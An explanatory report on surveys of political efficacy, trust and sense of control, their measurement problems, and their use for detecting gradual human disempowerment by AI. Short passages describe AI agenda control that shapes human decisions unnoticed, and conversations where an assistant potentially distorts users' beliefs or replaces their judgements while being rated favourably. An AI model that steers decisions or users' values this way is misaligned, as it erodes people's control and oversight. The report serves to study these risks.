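# Surveys of Perceived Agency, Political Efficacy and Sense of Control

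## What surveys of felt influence measure

In surveys of felt influence, people report how much say or control they believe they have over government, their jobs, their personal data or the course of their lives. Political scientists, psychologists and labour researchers developed these surveys largely separately, and mostly long before AI became a common concern. One of the oldest items is a statement that American election researchers first put to voters in 1952. The version in *Questionnaire Module Main Survey*, from the large British household study Understanding Society, reads "People like me don't have any say in what the government does." Respondents pick one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

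Researchers turn the answers into a percentage and compare it across years. In the American series, agreement rose from 31 percent in 1952 to 53 percent in 1996, according to figures that Malkoun (2016) takes from earlier work. Several steps lie between how much say people have and the percentage who agree. A change at any of these steps can change the percentage, even if people have as much say as before.

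### From a situation to an indicator

Felt influence is how much say or control a person believes they have, as they report it in a survey. Actual influence is how much a person's or group's wishes change outcomes, whatever they believe, and it depends on what would have happened if they had wanted something else. For example, suppose the government plans to close the maternity ward in a respondent's town. She signs a petition and writes to her member of parliament, and the ward stays open. If the ministry would have kept the ward anyway because the next hospital was full, the petitioners had no influence on the decision, even though they got what they wanted. The respondent could still report high felt influence and be mistaken.

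A respondent's belief about her own influence depends partly on what she notices. She sees a petition and its result, but not the ministry's figures on hospital beds, and she never hears about most government decisions. If a local newspaper started covering closures, her belief could change within a month even though her actual influence stayed the same.

She then has to judge whether one rescued ward amounts to "any say", and her answer depends on what she expects from a government. People differ in those expectations, and King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed a way to correct for this in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They wrote anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people with more or less political say, and had respondents rate those people on the same scale as themselves. Everyone rates the same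 invented people, so differences in the ratings reflect differences in standards, and researchers can adjust the self-ratings accordingly. In the raw answers, people in China reported more political efficacy than people in Mexico. The adjustment reversed the order because, as the Harvard blog post *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* explains, the Chinese respondents held lower standards for efficacy. The correction assumes that respondents understand the vignettes alike and judge the invented people by the standard they use for themselves. Still, the corrected order is more believable, because Mexico held competitive elections and China did not.

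The raw comparison lacked measurement invariance, the condition that a question works the same way in the groups or years being compared. Invariance can also fail within one country over time, or within one person, whose standards may change while her situation stays the same (researchers call this response shift). The phrase "people like me" is also somewhat vague, since each respondent decides whether it means nurses, women, the town or everyone without money.

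Next she has to choose the answer option closest to her judgement. Some people tend to agree with any statement, which survey researchers call acquiescence. This inflates the number who seem powerless when the statement is about having no say, and the number who seem content when it is positive, such as "Politicians care about what ordinary people think", from a short scale documented by the German social science institute GESIS. The American National Election Studies, the academic survey behind the series that began in 1952, tried rewriting its efficacy items so that the answer options describe the amount of say or care directly. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015), which compared both formats in the 2012 election study, notes that there had been little evidence that such rewriting improves the data. Acquiescence may distort answers to the older statements less than the theory suggests.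 In 2004 the Political Support in Canada survey gave a random half of its panel positively worded versions, and the comparison showed no sign that acquiescence had made Canadians look more powerless than they were.

The answer options have changed too. *Public Offices Don't Care*, a page that charts a related American item, lists two versions of its wording and a middle answer, "neither agree nor disagree", available only from 1988 onwards. When people can choose a middle answer, the share who agree may fall even if nobody has changed their mind. The General Social Survey, another long-running American study, included the statement about having no say, with five answer options, in seven of its surveys between 1996 and 2018. It also lets people answer "can't choose", which the codebook entry *poleff11* treats as missing data.

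Her answer becomes part of a sample. For a probability sample, researchers draw names or addresses at random from a list that covers the population, so they know each person's chance of selection and can calculate how much luck might have affected the result. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who volunteered to take online surveys, usually for pay. Nobody knows a given citizen's chance of being in the panel, so the error is harder to estimate.

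The response rate, the share of selected people who answer a survey, is never 100 percent. Researchers try to correct for the missing answers by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others until the sample resembles the population. If people under 45 make up half the population but a third of the sample, each of their answers counts 1.5 times, and each older person's answer counts 0.75 times. If 60 percent of the younger group and 40 percent of the older group agree that they have no say, weighting raises the overall estimate from about 47 to 50 percent. This works for traits such as age, which researchers can check against a census, but no census records whether people feel powerless. If people who think nobody listens to them also turn interviewers away, a survey will understate how common that feeling is, and weighting by age will leave most of that error in place.

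Interview mode, the channel through which people answer, matters for a similar reason. People may admit things on a web form that they would not tell an interviewer at their door, so a switch from interviewers to the web can look like a change of opinion. In 2020, ANES asked most of its post-election questions by web, phone and video call.

The yearly average can hide opposite changes in different groups. If professionals come to feel that they have more say, and the same number of manual workers come to feel that they have less, the average stays flat as long as the two shifts are equal in size. The average can also move when the population changes, for instance when a confident generation dies and a less confident one reaches voting age, even if no individual changes their answer.

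### Oneself, the system, a setting, an action

Survey questions on political efficacy, trust, life control and control at work are about different things, though writers on AI and human agency often cite them together as if they measured the same thing.

Some measures of felt influence are about the respondent. Internal political efficacy is the belief that one can understand politics and take part in it competently. Locus of control is whether a person believes that what happens to them depends on their own actions (an internal locus) or on luck, fate and powerful others (an external locus). Mastery is the general sense that one can handle the forces that affect one's life. Locus of control and mastery are similar, but a person may believe that effort generally decides how lives turn out and still feel unable to cope with their own.

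External political efficacy is the belief that government and officials respond to people like oneself, so it describes the political system at least as much as the respondent. A political science lecturer may score at the top on internal efficacy and at the bottom on external. Researchers in the 1950s nonetheless treated their efficacy items as measures of a single thing, though one of the four statements was about politics seeming too complicated to understand and another was about officials not caring. Political trust, which is also about the system, is the expectation that government or an institution will do what is right without being watched. It can differ from external efficacy, since a person can trust a competent government that never listens, or distrust a government and be sure that a large enough protest will make it respond.

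Other questions concern a single setting, such as work or the use of personal data. Questions about job control measure a worker's say over which tasks to do, and how, in what order and at what pace to do them. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), people used an AI agent and then rated statements about it, including separate ones on who could access their information, what the agent revealed and how it used the information it had.

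The narrowest construct is the sense of agency, the experience of causing an action and, through it, an effect. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, distinguishes explicit measures, which are questionnaires, from implicit ones. In the best-known implicit measure, based on intentional binding, people estimate the time between an action and its consequence, which tends to feel shorter when they acted voluntarily. Researchers have recently doubted that implicit measures predict much about how users fare, and the robot study relied on a six-item questionnaire. *Who Thinks First?* (2026), an experiment on writing with and without AI help, measured control with a single item and asked separately whether writers were content with the essay and whether they would publish it under their own name.

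In the table, quotation marks show exact wording; the other items paraphrase common forms.

| Construct | What the answer is about | Sample item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal political efficacy | Oneself, in politics | "I am good at understanding and assessing important political issues." | GESIS |
| Locus of control | Oneself, as a cause of events | Is what happens to you mostly your own doing, or mostly luck? | Paraphrase |
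| Mastery | Oneself, in life generally | I have little control over the things that happen to me. | Paraphrase |
| External political efficacy | The political system | "Public officials don't care much about what people like me think." | Understanding Society |
| Political trust | The political system | How often can you trust the government to do what is right? | Paraphrase |
| Job control | The workplace | I can decide in what order I do my tasks. | Paraphrase |
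| Control over data | One service or device | "I believe I can control my personal information provided to this AI agent." | *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* |
| Sense of agency | A single action or task | "I felt in control during the writing process" | *Who Thinks First?* |

Combining mastery and external efficacy into one score of felt influence could hide changes in both, because a rise in one can offset a fall in the other. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and home visits. Many felt more capable since they had started using AI. They wrote emails faster, understood their own moods better and prepared for difficult conversations. A few felt better able to deal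 with institutions, including a father in Singapore who could now question the clinicians treating his autistic son. But people who gained in these ways rarely felt more power over larger structures, and one participant, a German actor, felt powerless about what AI would do to society. The sample is small, and the researchers chose people who used AI heavily, so the study cannot show how common this pattern is. It does show that a person's mastery could plausibly rise while her external efficacy falls.

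### Why gradual disempowerment makes the answers interesting

Recent interest in these old questions comes largely from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces human participation, without any AI system seizing power. People influence these systems partly through explicit channels, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly implicitly, because the systems need them. A state that depends on taxes on wages, and on soldiers and clerks to carry out its orders, has reasons to keep those people reasonably content, and a firm that needs workers has to offer terms they will accept. If AI does the work more cheaply, each firm and agency has a reason to switch, and this dependence shrinks. The explicit channels weaken too, since people without wages have less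 to spend. Losses in one domain then lead to losses in the others, for example when those who gain economic power use it to shape opinion and legislation.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a related one, and identifies a common assumption in such accounts, that AI progresses without interruption while humans gradually lose power. Even with that dispute unsettled, it would be useful to have a way to check for such a loss. Turnout figures might not reveal it, because elections and shops could go on much as before while voters and customers lost influence.

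One approach is to count what AI does. The website *Tracking AI Influence*, for example, gathers metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposals of this sort do not distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If all programmers have AI write their code, they may have lost control of their work, or they may be getting far more of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell AI that augments people from AI that displaces them. The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews, and lists people's own reports among the possible signs of disempowerment. It also suggests testing human overseers without relying on self-report, by sending them cases they ought to flag and checking whether they flag them or simply approve whatever the AI decided.

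Surveys of felt influence are attractive as a second kind of evidence because they concern people's relation to the system rather than the volume of AI use, they cover politics as well as work, and some series began decades before chatbots.

These surveys may not detect the loss that worries Kulveit and colleagues. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) observe that no widely accepted metrics exist for this erosion, and propose to measure it without asking anyone how they feel. They look at decisive coalitions, meaning groups whose members can settle a decision if they act together. In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three are decisive. If two AI systems are given votes, a majority becomes four of seven, so three people no longer suffice, but two people and the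 two AI systems do. The members would probably notice that change. They might well miss what Moon and Boudreaux call AI agenda control, in which AI systems shape the alternatives that reach the human decision-makers. In that case the five people are still the only voters, any three can still win, and each could truthfully tell an interviewer that she feels as much in control as ever.

Some evidence suggests that people can also like interactions that put their judgement at risk. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that the exchange might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users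 had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm drew a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. A thumbs-up rates a reply and is little direct evidence of felt control, and the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people will reliably complain as they lose influence.

How far researchers can rely on these surveys depends on two questions. The first is whether people whose wishes count for less report having less say. The second is whether researchers can still trust the answers if AI changes the standards by which people judge their own influence and language models start filling in the questionnaires for them.

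## Political efficacy in long-running election studies

The longest record of how much influence people feel they have over politics comes from the American election surveys that ANES now runs. In 1952 researchers at the University of Michigan read voters a handful of statements about politics and asked whether they agreed. In *The Voter Decides* (1954), Angus Campbell, Gerald Gurin and Warren Miller turned the answers into a measure of what they called the sense of political efficacy, roughly the feeling that ordinary people can affect politics by taking part in it. They had chosen statements that seemed relevant at the time rather than deriving them from a theory, and political scientists spent the following decades working out what the statements measure.

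### How one scale became two

Campbell and his colleagues counted agreement as low efficacy and combined the answers into one score, which makes sense only if all the statements measure the same thing. Robert Lane questioned this in *Political Life* (1959), pointing out that people who feel effective hold two different beliefs, that they are competent and that the government is responsive. In 1974 George Balch showed that the original items did not relate to other attitudes in the same way, as they should have if they measured a single feeling. Researchers have since distinguished internal efficacy (seeing oneself as competent) from external efficacy (seeing the government as responsive).

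The table shows how the main items are usually sorted. Quotation marks show exact wording. The years come mostly from the ANES codebook (2026), which documents every version of each question.

| Statement | Usual dimension | In the American series |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't think public officials care much what people like me think." | External | Since 1952, later shortened |
| "People like me don't have any say about what the government does." | External | Since 1952 |
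| Voting is the only way people like me can have a say. | Internal, with doubts | 1952 to 1980 |
| Politics sometimes seems too complicated for a person like me to understand. | Internal, disputed | 1952 to 2012, then only in a new format |
| "Parties are only interested in people's votes but not in their opinions." | External | 1968 to 1980 |
| "I consider myself to be well qualified to participate in politics." | Internal | First asked in 1988 |

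The statement that voting is the only way to have a say in government is flawed because people can disagree with it for opposite reasons. Someone who writes to officials and joins campaigns will disagree because she has other ways to be heard. Someone who thinks that even voting is useless may also disagree, and the scoring then counts him as confident. Philip Converse found that confident answers to this item kept rising from 1952 to 1968, while those to the other three original items rose in the 1950s and fell in the 1960s.

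Researchers argued longer about the statement that politics is too complicated, which they used for years as their main measure of internal efficacy. The answer depends on how people see politics as well as how competent they feel. A tax lawyer might agree because she knows how much of a budget deal happens in private. She would then score lower on competence than a man who never follows the news and disagrees because he thinks politics is simple and everyone in it is corrupt.

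Shingles (1987), in *New Measures of Subjective Political Efficacy and Political Trust*, argued that the traditional "internal" questions measured external efficacy. He used this to explain why white Americans scored higher on internal efficacy than Black Americans in the 1968 election study, when a 1967 survey by the research organisation NORC had found the opposite. If the election study's questions partly measured what people thought of the government, Black respondents could have scored low on them without doubting their own abilities.

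By then the organisers of the election study had asked Stephen Craig, Richard Niemi and Shingles to write better questions, and they tested the new questions in a national pilot survey in 1987. Shingles analysed 37 old and new questions using factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. If the internal and external questions form separate groups, that is evidence for two separate attitudes. He ran the analysis on 346 respondents and again on the 157 who knew more than average about politics.

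Shingles acknowledged that factor analysis works best when the underlying attitudes are largely independent, which political efficacy and trust are not. A person who succeeds in influencing the government may become more confident in both herself and the system. Many respondents may also not distinguish between current politicians and the institutions they work in, let alone between trusting a politician and expecting him to respond. In Shingles's distinction, people who trust officials expect good policy even if they don't participate, whereas people with high external efficacy expect their participation to change policy.

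Of the fifteen questions that he recommended for the 1988 study, only one came unchanged from the traditional set, and two more were nearly identical to older ones. The new internal questions did best. Craig, Niemi and Glenn Silver published an account of the pilot items in 1990, and in 1991 Niemi, Craig and Franco Mattei published a four-item scale of internal efficacy from the 1988 study. According to the measurement database EMERGE, respondents choose one of five answers to each item, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and the total runs from 0 to 16. The items are about the respondent's own abilities, not the government. Other surveys have since borrowed from this family of questions. Understanding Society, for example, asks Britons whether they think they are better informed about politics than most people.

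To measure external efficacy, ANES kept using its two statements from 1952, that officials don't care and that people have no say, because replacing them would have ended the series. The most cited trend in how much political influence people feel they have therefore comes from two negatively worded statements that researchers chose before they had a theory of efficacy. Americans have responded to nearly the same statements for over seventy years, which is rare in survey research.

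### The American decline

ANES averages the scores for the two statements to produce an external efficacy index. Agreeing with a statement scores 0, disagreeing scores 100, and "neither agree nor disagree" scores 50. A respondent who agrees that officials don't care and chooses the middle answer on having no say gets 25. If she answers only one, that answer alone determines her score. The index doesn't measure how strongly she agrees, because the early surveys mostly offered only "agree" and "disagree", and later answers have to fit the same categories.

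Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026), in *Public opinion trends in American society*, tracked external efficacy, rescaled from 0 to 100, through the whole series. The mean fell from 67.8 in 1952 to 46.8 in 2000 and 22.1 in 2024. Slightly more than half of the 46-point fall came after 2000. They describe a steady decline since a small recovery in the 1990s.

These are very low numbers. A mean of 22.1 in 2024 means that at least 56 percent of the answers agreed with a statement of powerlessness. The share was 56 percent if all the other answers were in the middle, and higher if any disagreed. In 1952, when there was no middle answer, about a third of the answers agreed.

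The decline has also removed some old differences between groups. Democrats used to report less external efficacy than Republicans, and Black Americans less than white Americans, but Druckman and colleagues found neither gap in the most recent data. Men and women report similar external efficacy, even though women tend to be less confident that they understand politics. This is one more reason to keep the internal and external questions separate. Regional differences seem to have disappeared earlier. *The (Dis)Connection Between Political Culture and External Efficacy*, which used data from 1952 to 2008, found that areas with different traditions about the role of government differed in external efficacy only until around 1980.

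The groups converged because scores fell further among those that used to score higher, so the convergence is not good news for those that used to score lower. Part of it may also be mechanical, since a group whose average is already close to zero cannot fall much more.

Education shows a similar pattern. The blog post *I don't make the rules, part 2* (2021) split responses to the "no say" statement by whether people had a college degree. In the 1950s more than 90 percent of graduates rejected the statement. Rejection has since declined in both groups, and apparently faster among graduates, which does not fit the popular belief that educated people are content while the working class despairs. Nor can the growing share of graduates in the population explain the overall decline. Graduates have usually felt more influential than other people, so their enormous growth in share since 1952 would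 have raised average efficacy if nothing else had changed. The fall within each group must therefore be larger than the fall in the average.

The surveys provide much weaker evidence on whether Americans also lost confidence in their own political abilities. In the ANES list of published trends, the agree/disagree version of "politics is too complicated" ends in 2012. A version that asks how often politics seems too complicated begins in 2008, as does a separate question about understanding political issues. In the 2024 ANES questionnaire, the new version has five answers from "always" to "never" and drops the phrase "a person like me". Someone who would have disagreed with the old statement may well answer "some of the time" to the new one, so joining the two series would show a change even if people's views had stayed the same.

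There is thus no internal efficacy series as long as the external one, and even the internal data from before 2012 rely on the item whose meaning Shingles disputed. The external series alone can't show whether people just came to see the government as less responsive or whether some of the decline was a general loss of confidence, which would have lowered internal efficacy too.

### How much of the fall is real

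The most obvious possible cause is the change in answer options. The ANES added a middle answer in 1988 and also changed how it presented the options. According to its codebook, interviewers had read them aloud until then, and from 1988 respondents in most years saw them in a booklet. The ANES also changed one statement from "I don't think public officials care much" to "Public officials don't care much" in 1990, restored the old wording in 1992, and switched permanently to the new wording in 1994.

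An invented example shows what a middle answer can do. Of 100 people who have to choose, 50 reject the "no say" statement and 50 agree with it, so the mean is 50. Now the survey offers a middle answer, and 20 of the rejecters and 10 of the agreers take it. That leaves 30 people who reject the statement, 40 who agree and 30 in the middle. Nobody has changed their mind about the government. If the middle scores 50, the mean is

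(30 × 100 + 30 × 50 + 40 × 0) / 100 = 45.

An analyst who counts only the rejections gets 30 instead and would report a collapse. The ANES rule is much less sensitive, because people who move to the middle from opposite sides cancel each other out. If 15 people had moved from each side, the mean would have stayed at 50. Leaving out the middle group doesn't solve the problem either, because the ratio used in the 2021 blog post, people who disagree to people who agree, falls from 1 to 0.75 in the example.

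The middle answer may have exaggerated the decline in the real series, but it can't have produced all of it. If everyone who chose the middle in 2024 would have rejected the statements when forced to choose, and everyone who agreed would still have agreed, each score of 50 would become 100. The mean could then at most double, from 22.1 to 44.2, which is still about 24 points below the 1952 mean. Even that assumption is far too generous, since some of the people in the middle would surely have agreed.

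This problem mostly doesn't affect the fall since 2000. Respondents could choose a middle answer in both 2000 and 2024, and the wording of the two statements was the same. The main difference is that people interviewed by telephone in 2000 heard three options, while others chose among five. The mean fell by almost 25 points between those years, so researchers need another explanation for this drop. The earlier part of the decline is harder to judge because the format changed during it, though Converse's finding about the 1960s shows that efficacy was falling long before anyone added a middle answer.

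The General Social Survey also asks the "no say" question and has its own sample, so it can be used to check the ANES results. *I don't make the rules, part 2* reports that the two surveys have only four years in common, but that their results match well in those years. The ANES results are therefore unlikely to be due to a peculiarity of its sample, at least up to 2016.

#### From the doorstep to the web

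ANES started interviewing some people online in 2012. In the 2016 study, ANES (2017) counted 3,090 internet interviews and 1,181 face-to-face interviews. The pandemic prevented face-to-face interviews in 2020, and the *ANES derived variable codebook* lists 94.8 percent of that year's pre-election interviews as web, 3.7 percent as video and 1.5 percent as telephone.

People may be franker on a screen than with an interviewer, so the switch to web surveys could lower efficacy scores without any change in how people feel. The two modes can also attract different people. In its public charts, ANES uses only the face-to-face interviews for 2012, because the online answers that year differed significantly on many questions. It says the differences were much smaller in later years, after it changed how it recruited people for the web survey.

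Druckman and colleagues combined the survey modes for their main results, then repeated the analysis with only the face-to-face interviews and reported the same general trends. This is probably the best evidence that the switch to the web did not create the decline, but the face-to-face series has no data for 2020. The repeated analysis also cannot correct for a change in who agrees to an interview, which affected every mode.

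#### The people who say no

The ANES response rate fell from 70 percent in 1976 to 61 percent in 2000. In 2024 it was 33 percent for the face-to-face survey and 38 percent for the web survey. This decline would not bias the estimates if the people who refuse felt the same as those who answer.

People who answer election surveys don't always feel the same as people who decline them. Druckman and colleagues note that the 2024 study missed the presidential vote by about 5.7 percentage points. Supporters of Donald Trump are less likely to accept invitations to probability surveys, and weighting has not fully corrected for this. One possible reason is that people who distrust institutions turn down surveys and disproportionately support Trump. If so, the surveys miss some of the people who feel least heard, and external efficacy is even lower than the published figures.

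It is still worth asking how different the refusers would have to be to explain the decline away. Take the 33 percent who responded, with a mean of 22.1, and ask what mean the other 67 percent would need for the whole population to reach the level of 2000, which was 46.8. The equation is

0.33 × 22.1 + 0.67 × x = 46.8,

which gives x ≈ 59. The people who shut the door on a university survey would have to feel far more listened to than the people who let the interviewer in. This is a rough calculation, since it ignores weighting and takes the 2000 figure as correct although 39 percent refused then as well. But it would take a strange population to make it work, and what researchers know about refusers suggests the opposite.

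#### What the respondents may have meant

So Americans have become much more likely to say that officials don't care and that they themselves have no say, but the level of the index depends heavily on how the question is phrased. In 2015, when the ANES decline was well under way, Pew Research Center's *Beyond Distrust* had people choose between pairs of opposing statements. It found that 58 percent said voting gives people like them some say in how government runs things, while 39 percent said voting doesn't really affect how government runs things. Half said that ordinary citizens can do a lot to influence the government in Washington if they make the effort.

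These numbers make it unlikely that nearly everyone in the country feels powerless. Pew's format removes the pull towards agreeing with whatever the interviewer reads out, and its statements are also milder. Agreeing that voting gives people "some say" takes less optimism than rejecting a complaint about officials. The question about citizens who make the effort concerns what people could do, so someone who never makes the effort may still say yes. Comparisons between groups in Pew's results also depend heavily on the question. Seventy percent of people with a postgraduate degree said that voting gives them a say, against 51 percent of those with no more than a high school diploma, but education made no difference to answers about whether citizens can influence Washington.

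External efficacy may also rise and fall with people's opinion of how the government is doing. McBrayer, Baumgaertner and Justwan's *The Effects of COVID-19 on External Political Efficacy* found that in April 2020, a few weeks into the pandemic, Americans who rated the federal response more highly reported more external efficacy. The direction of cause is uncertain, since people who feel heard may rate the government more generously. But if approval does affect the answers, the index could rise under a competent government that ignores public opinion and fall under an incompetent one that follows every poll. Part of the long decline in external efficacy could then reflect disappointment with results, in a period when Americans' confidence in many institutions also fell.

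People answer the same two sentences with both "they don't listen to me" and "they are doing a bad job" in mind, and the two are hard to separate. For an indicator of lost influence, this is a bigger problem than the middle answer option or web interviewing, whose effects are limited in size and which researchers can estimate. Most of the decline happened before chatbots existed, so they can't have caused that part. A further fall in the next few years would look much like a continuation of the old trend, however much AI had contributed to it.

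### Whether other countries show the same decline

If political efficacy were falling in every rich democracy, an American cause, such as the growing hostility between the two parties, would explain less of the fall in the United States. Three large international projects include related questions, but each measures something slightly different, and none goes back to the 1950s.

The International Social Survey Programme, a group of national surveys that share a set of questions each year, has used the same "no say" statement with five answer options in its modules on citizenship and on the role of government. The General Social Survey is its American member. Each module returns only about once a decade, and with so few readings, a corruption scandal in one of those years can make a country appear to be in a long decline in efficacy.

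The European Social Survey, which runs every two years, asks how much the political system in a country allows people like the respondent to have a say in what the government does, with answers from "not at all" to "a great deal". This wording avoids the agree/disagree problem, and the shorter gaps between surveys make it easier to distinguish a trend from a temporary dip. But the survey added the question only in 2014, with a scale from 0 to 10, and switched to the current verbal answers in the following round. Most of the American decline was over by 2014, so the European data cannot show whether Europeans had experienced a similar fall earlier.

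The Comparative Study of Electoral Systems adds questions to national post-election studies. Its best-known efficacy items ask whether it makes a difference who is in power and whether it makes a difference who people vote for. ANES also charts the question about who is in power, for 2008 to 2020. That question measures whether people think elections have consequences, not whether they feel heard. A voter who fears the other party may be certain that it matters a great deal who governs and also that neither party cares what she thinks. As parties move further apart, answers to this question could become more positive while the ANES index keeps falling.

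This means that nobody can place a European country on the American scale and say whether external efficacy has fallen more or less there than in the United States. Comparing levels between countries is risky even when the wording is identical, as the Chinese and Mexican answers showed before researchers adjusted them with anchoring vignettes. Changes within a country are safer to compare, provided that people's standards stay roughly constant. The best test would be to check whether most of the countries that have repeated the "no say" statement in the International Social Survey Programme moved in the same direction as the United States over the same years. Without such evidence, it would be premature to treat the long American decline in external efficacy as a general feature of modern democracies.

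## Trust in government and institutions

Pollsters have measured political trust more often and in far more countries than external efficacy, so trust data fill some of the gaps in the efficacy data. But trust is a less direct measure of whether people feel powerless, because a government can do what is right without listening to the public.

### Trust in Washington since 1958

The standard American question is how much of the time people think they can trust the government in Washington to do what is right. Analysts usually report the share who answer "just about always" or "most of the time". The election study now called ANES first used the question in 1958. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) combines the study's results with those of Pew Research Center, Gallup and several news organisations.

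Trust was 73 percent in 1958 and 77 percent in 1964. It fell during the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal to 36 percent in 1974, then to 25 percent in 1980. It recovered to the forties in the mid-1980s, fell to about 20 percent in 1994 and rose again as the economy grew. In September 2025, the latest reading, it was 17 percent, including 2 percent who answered "just about always".

People who think the government does right only some of the time count as not trusting it, so the other 83 percent probably include many mild sceptics. Polls taken at almost the same time can also differ widely. In October 2008, ANES found that 31 percent trusted the government, while a CBS/New York Times poll found 17 percent, so a change of a few points from one poll to the next may not reflect a real change in trust.

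Trust in government fluctuates much more than external efficacy does. In CBS/New York Times polls, it was 25 percent in October 1990, 47 percent in March 1991, just after the Gulf War, and 22 percent in October 1992. It rose again from 31 percent in January 2001 to 55 percent that October, after the September 11 attacks. Americans were rallying behind their government in both periods, and it is hard to believe that they had gained a say over it.

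Trust also depends on which party holds the presidency. In May 2024, under Joe Biden, 35 percent of Democrats and 11 percent of Republicans trusted the government. By September 2025, under Donald Trump, 9 percent of Democrats and 26 percent of Republicans did. Republicans' sense of political success rose even more than their trust. According to Pew Research Center's *On the Country's 250th Anniversary* (2026), the share of Republicans who thought their side was winning more often than losing rose from 15 percent in 2024 to 60 percent in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 36 to 10 percent.

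Some of this swing may reflect actual influence, since people whose party governs tend to get more of what they want. But when one party's supporters gain what the other's lose, the swing is weak evidence of whether citizens as a whole have gained or lost influence.

### Rejecting the system or disliking the people in charge

In 1974, two political scientists debated in the *American Political Science Review* what the early decline in trust meant. Arthur Miller's *Political Issues and Trust in Government* attributed the fall between 1964 and 1970 to policy. People with centrist views on Vietnam and racial integration trusted the government more than people to their left or right. Those on the left wanted faster social change, those on the right wanted more social control, and both groups were dissatisfied with what the two parties offered. A change of president would not satisfy them, and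 Miller thought their discontent could eventually turn against the political system.

Jack Citrin replied in the same issue that the trust question can't distinguish people who reject the system from people who dislike whoever is in office or simply repeat the usual cynical remarks about politicians. Many respondents with low trust scores were proud of the American form of government. He compared Americans to baseball fans who boo the home team in a bad season but will cheer again after a few wins, perhaps with some new players.

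If Miller was right, low trust is partly a complaint about lack of influence, because people who can't get what they want from either party gain little by voting. Citrin's view that trust mostly reflects approval implies that it should recover among people whose party wins the presidency. Bell's figures, which count independents with the party they lean towards, allow a rough check of this.

| Year | President's party | All adults | Supporters of the president's party | Supporters of the other party |
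|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Democratic | 77% | 80% | 73% |
| 1972 | Republican | 53% | 62% | 48% |
| 1984 | Republican | 44% | 50% | 41% |
| 1996 | Democratic | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| 2004 | Republican | 46% | 61% | 35% |
| 2012 | Democratic | 22% | 29% | 16% |
| 2025 | Republican | 17% | 26% | 9% |

Citrin's account fits the difference between the last two columns and the high value among Republicans in 2004. It doesn't explain as well the fall from 80 to 26 percent among people whose own party held the White House. The comparison is imperfect, since the 2025 figures come from Pew and the others from ANES, and the kinds of people who call themselves Democrats or Republicans have changed since 1964. Still, dislike of the current president can't explain most of the decline. That doesn't prove Miller right either, because people may have become more cynical about politicians, or more disappointed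 with what governments of both parties achieve, without feeling less able to influence them.

### Confidence in institutions

Other surveys ask about institutions one at a time. In June 2026 Gallup (2026) asked 1,001 Americans by telephone how much confidence "you, yourself, have in each one". The options were "a great deal", "quite a lot", "some" and "very little", and each institution's score is the percentage who chose either of the top two. Small business scored 67 percent, the military 61, the police 45, the presidency and the Supreme Court 27 each, and Congress 9. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports an average score of 27 percent for the 14 institutions that Gallup has asked about every year since 1993, one point above the record low of 2023.

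This average is a poor measure of political influence. The unelected military scores highest of the 14 institutions, while Congress, whose members voters choose directly, scores lowest. The average also includes banks, churches and television news.

Many of the changes have obvious causes. Confidence in organised religion dropped from 60 to 45 percent between 2001 and 2002, when the Catholic Church's sexual abuse scandal became national news. Confidence in banks fell from 53 percent in 2004 to 21 percent in 2012, after the financial crisis. Confidence in the medical system rose from 36 to 51 percent in the first months of the pandemic, but was back at 38 percent within two years. A majority had expressed confidence in the police in every reading from 1993 to 2019, but Gallup's *U.S. Confidence in Institutions Mostly Flat, but Police Up* notes a fall to 48 percent in 2020, after the killing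 of George Floyd.

Ratings of political institutions depend heavily on who runs them and what they decide. Confidence in the presidency was 26 percent in June 2008, under George W. Bush, and 51 percent a year later, under Barack Obama. In June 2026, 74 percent of Republicans and 4 percent of Democrats had confidence in it. The Supreme Court's ratings have swung similarly, even though its justices serve for life. Axios' *Supreme Court joins Trump, Congress in job approval slump* (2026) reports that Republican approval of the court fell from 79 to 58 percent in a year. Gallup thinks the drop may reflect frustration with rulings against Trump on tariffs and birthright citizenship.

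A stable average can hide these swings. In 2025 average confidence in nine institutions stayed at 28 percent, but Gallup's *Democrats' Confidence in U.S. Institutions Sinks to New Low* found that confidence had fallen five points among Democrats and risen nine among Republicans. A year later the gap between the parties was 13 points, the widest on record.

The General Social Survey has included a similar question since the 1970s, but it is about confidence in the people who run each institution. This should make its answers more sensitive to changes of leadership than Gallup's, though the ratings of the presidency suggest that Gallup's respondents also judge the occupant rather than the office. Both surveys show the same general trend. Druckman and colleagues found large declines in the General Social Survey series, as well as new differences between the parties. Republicans and Democrats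 disagreed mainly about organised labour and business fifty years ago, and they now also disagree about education, science and organised religion.

### Which institutions have lost trust across democracies

Political scientists disagreed for years about whether trust was falling across democracies, partly because they looked at different institutions. *A crisis of political trust?* (Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues, 2025) tried to resolve the disagreement using 3,377 surveys conducted in 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. It separated representative institutions (parliaments, governments and parties) from institutions that implement decisions (the civil service, the legal system and the police). Because the surveys used different scales, the study reduced every answer to trust or no trust, then estimated the trends the surveys shared.

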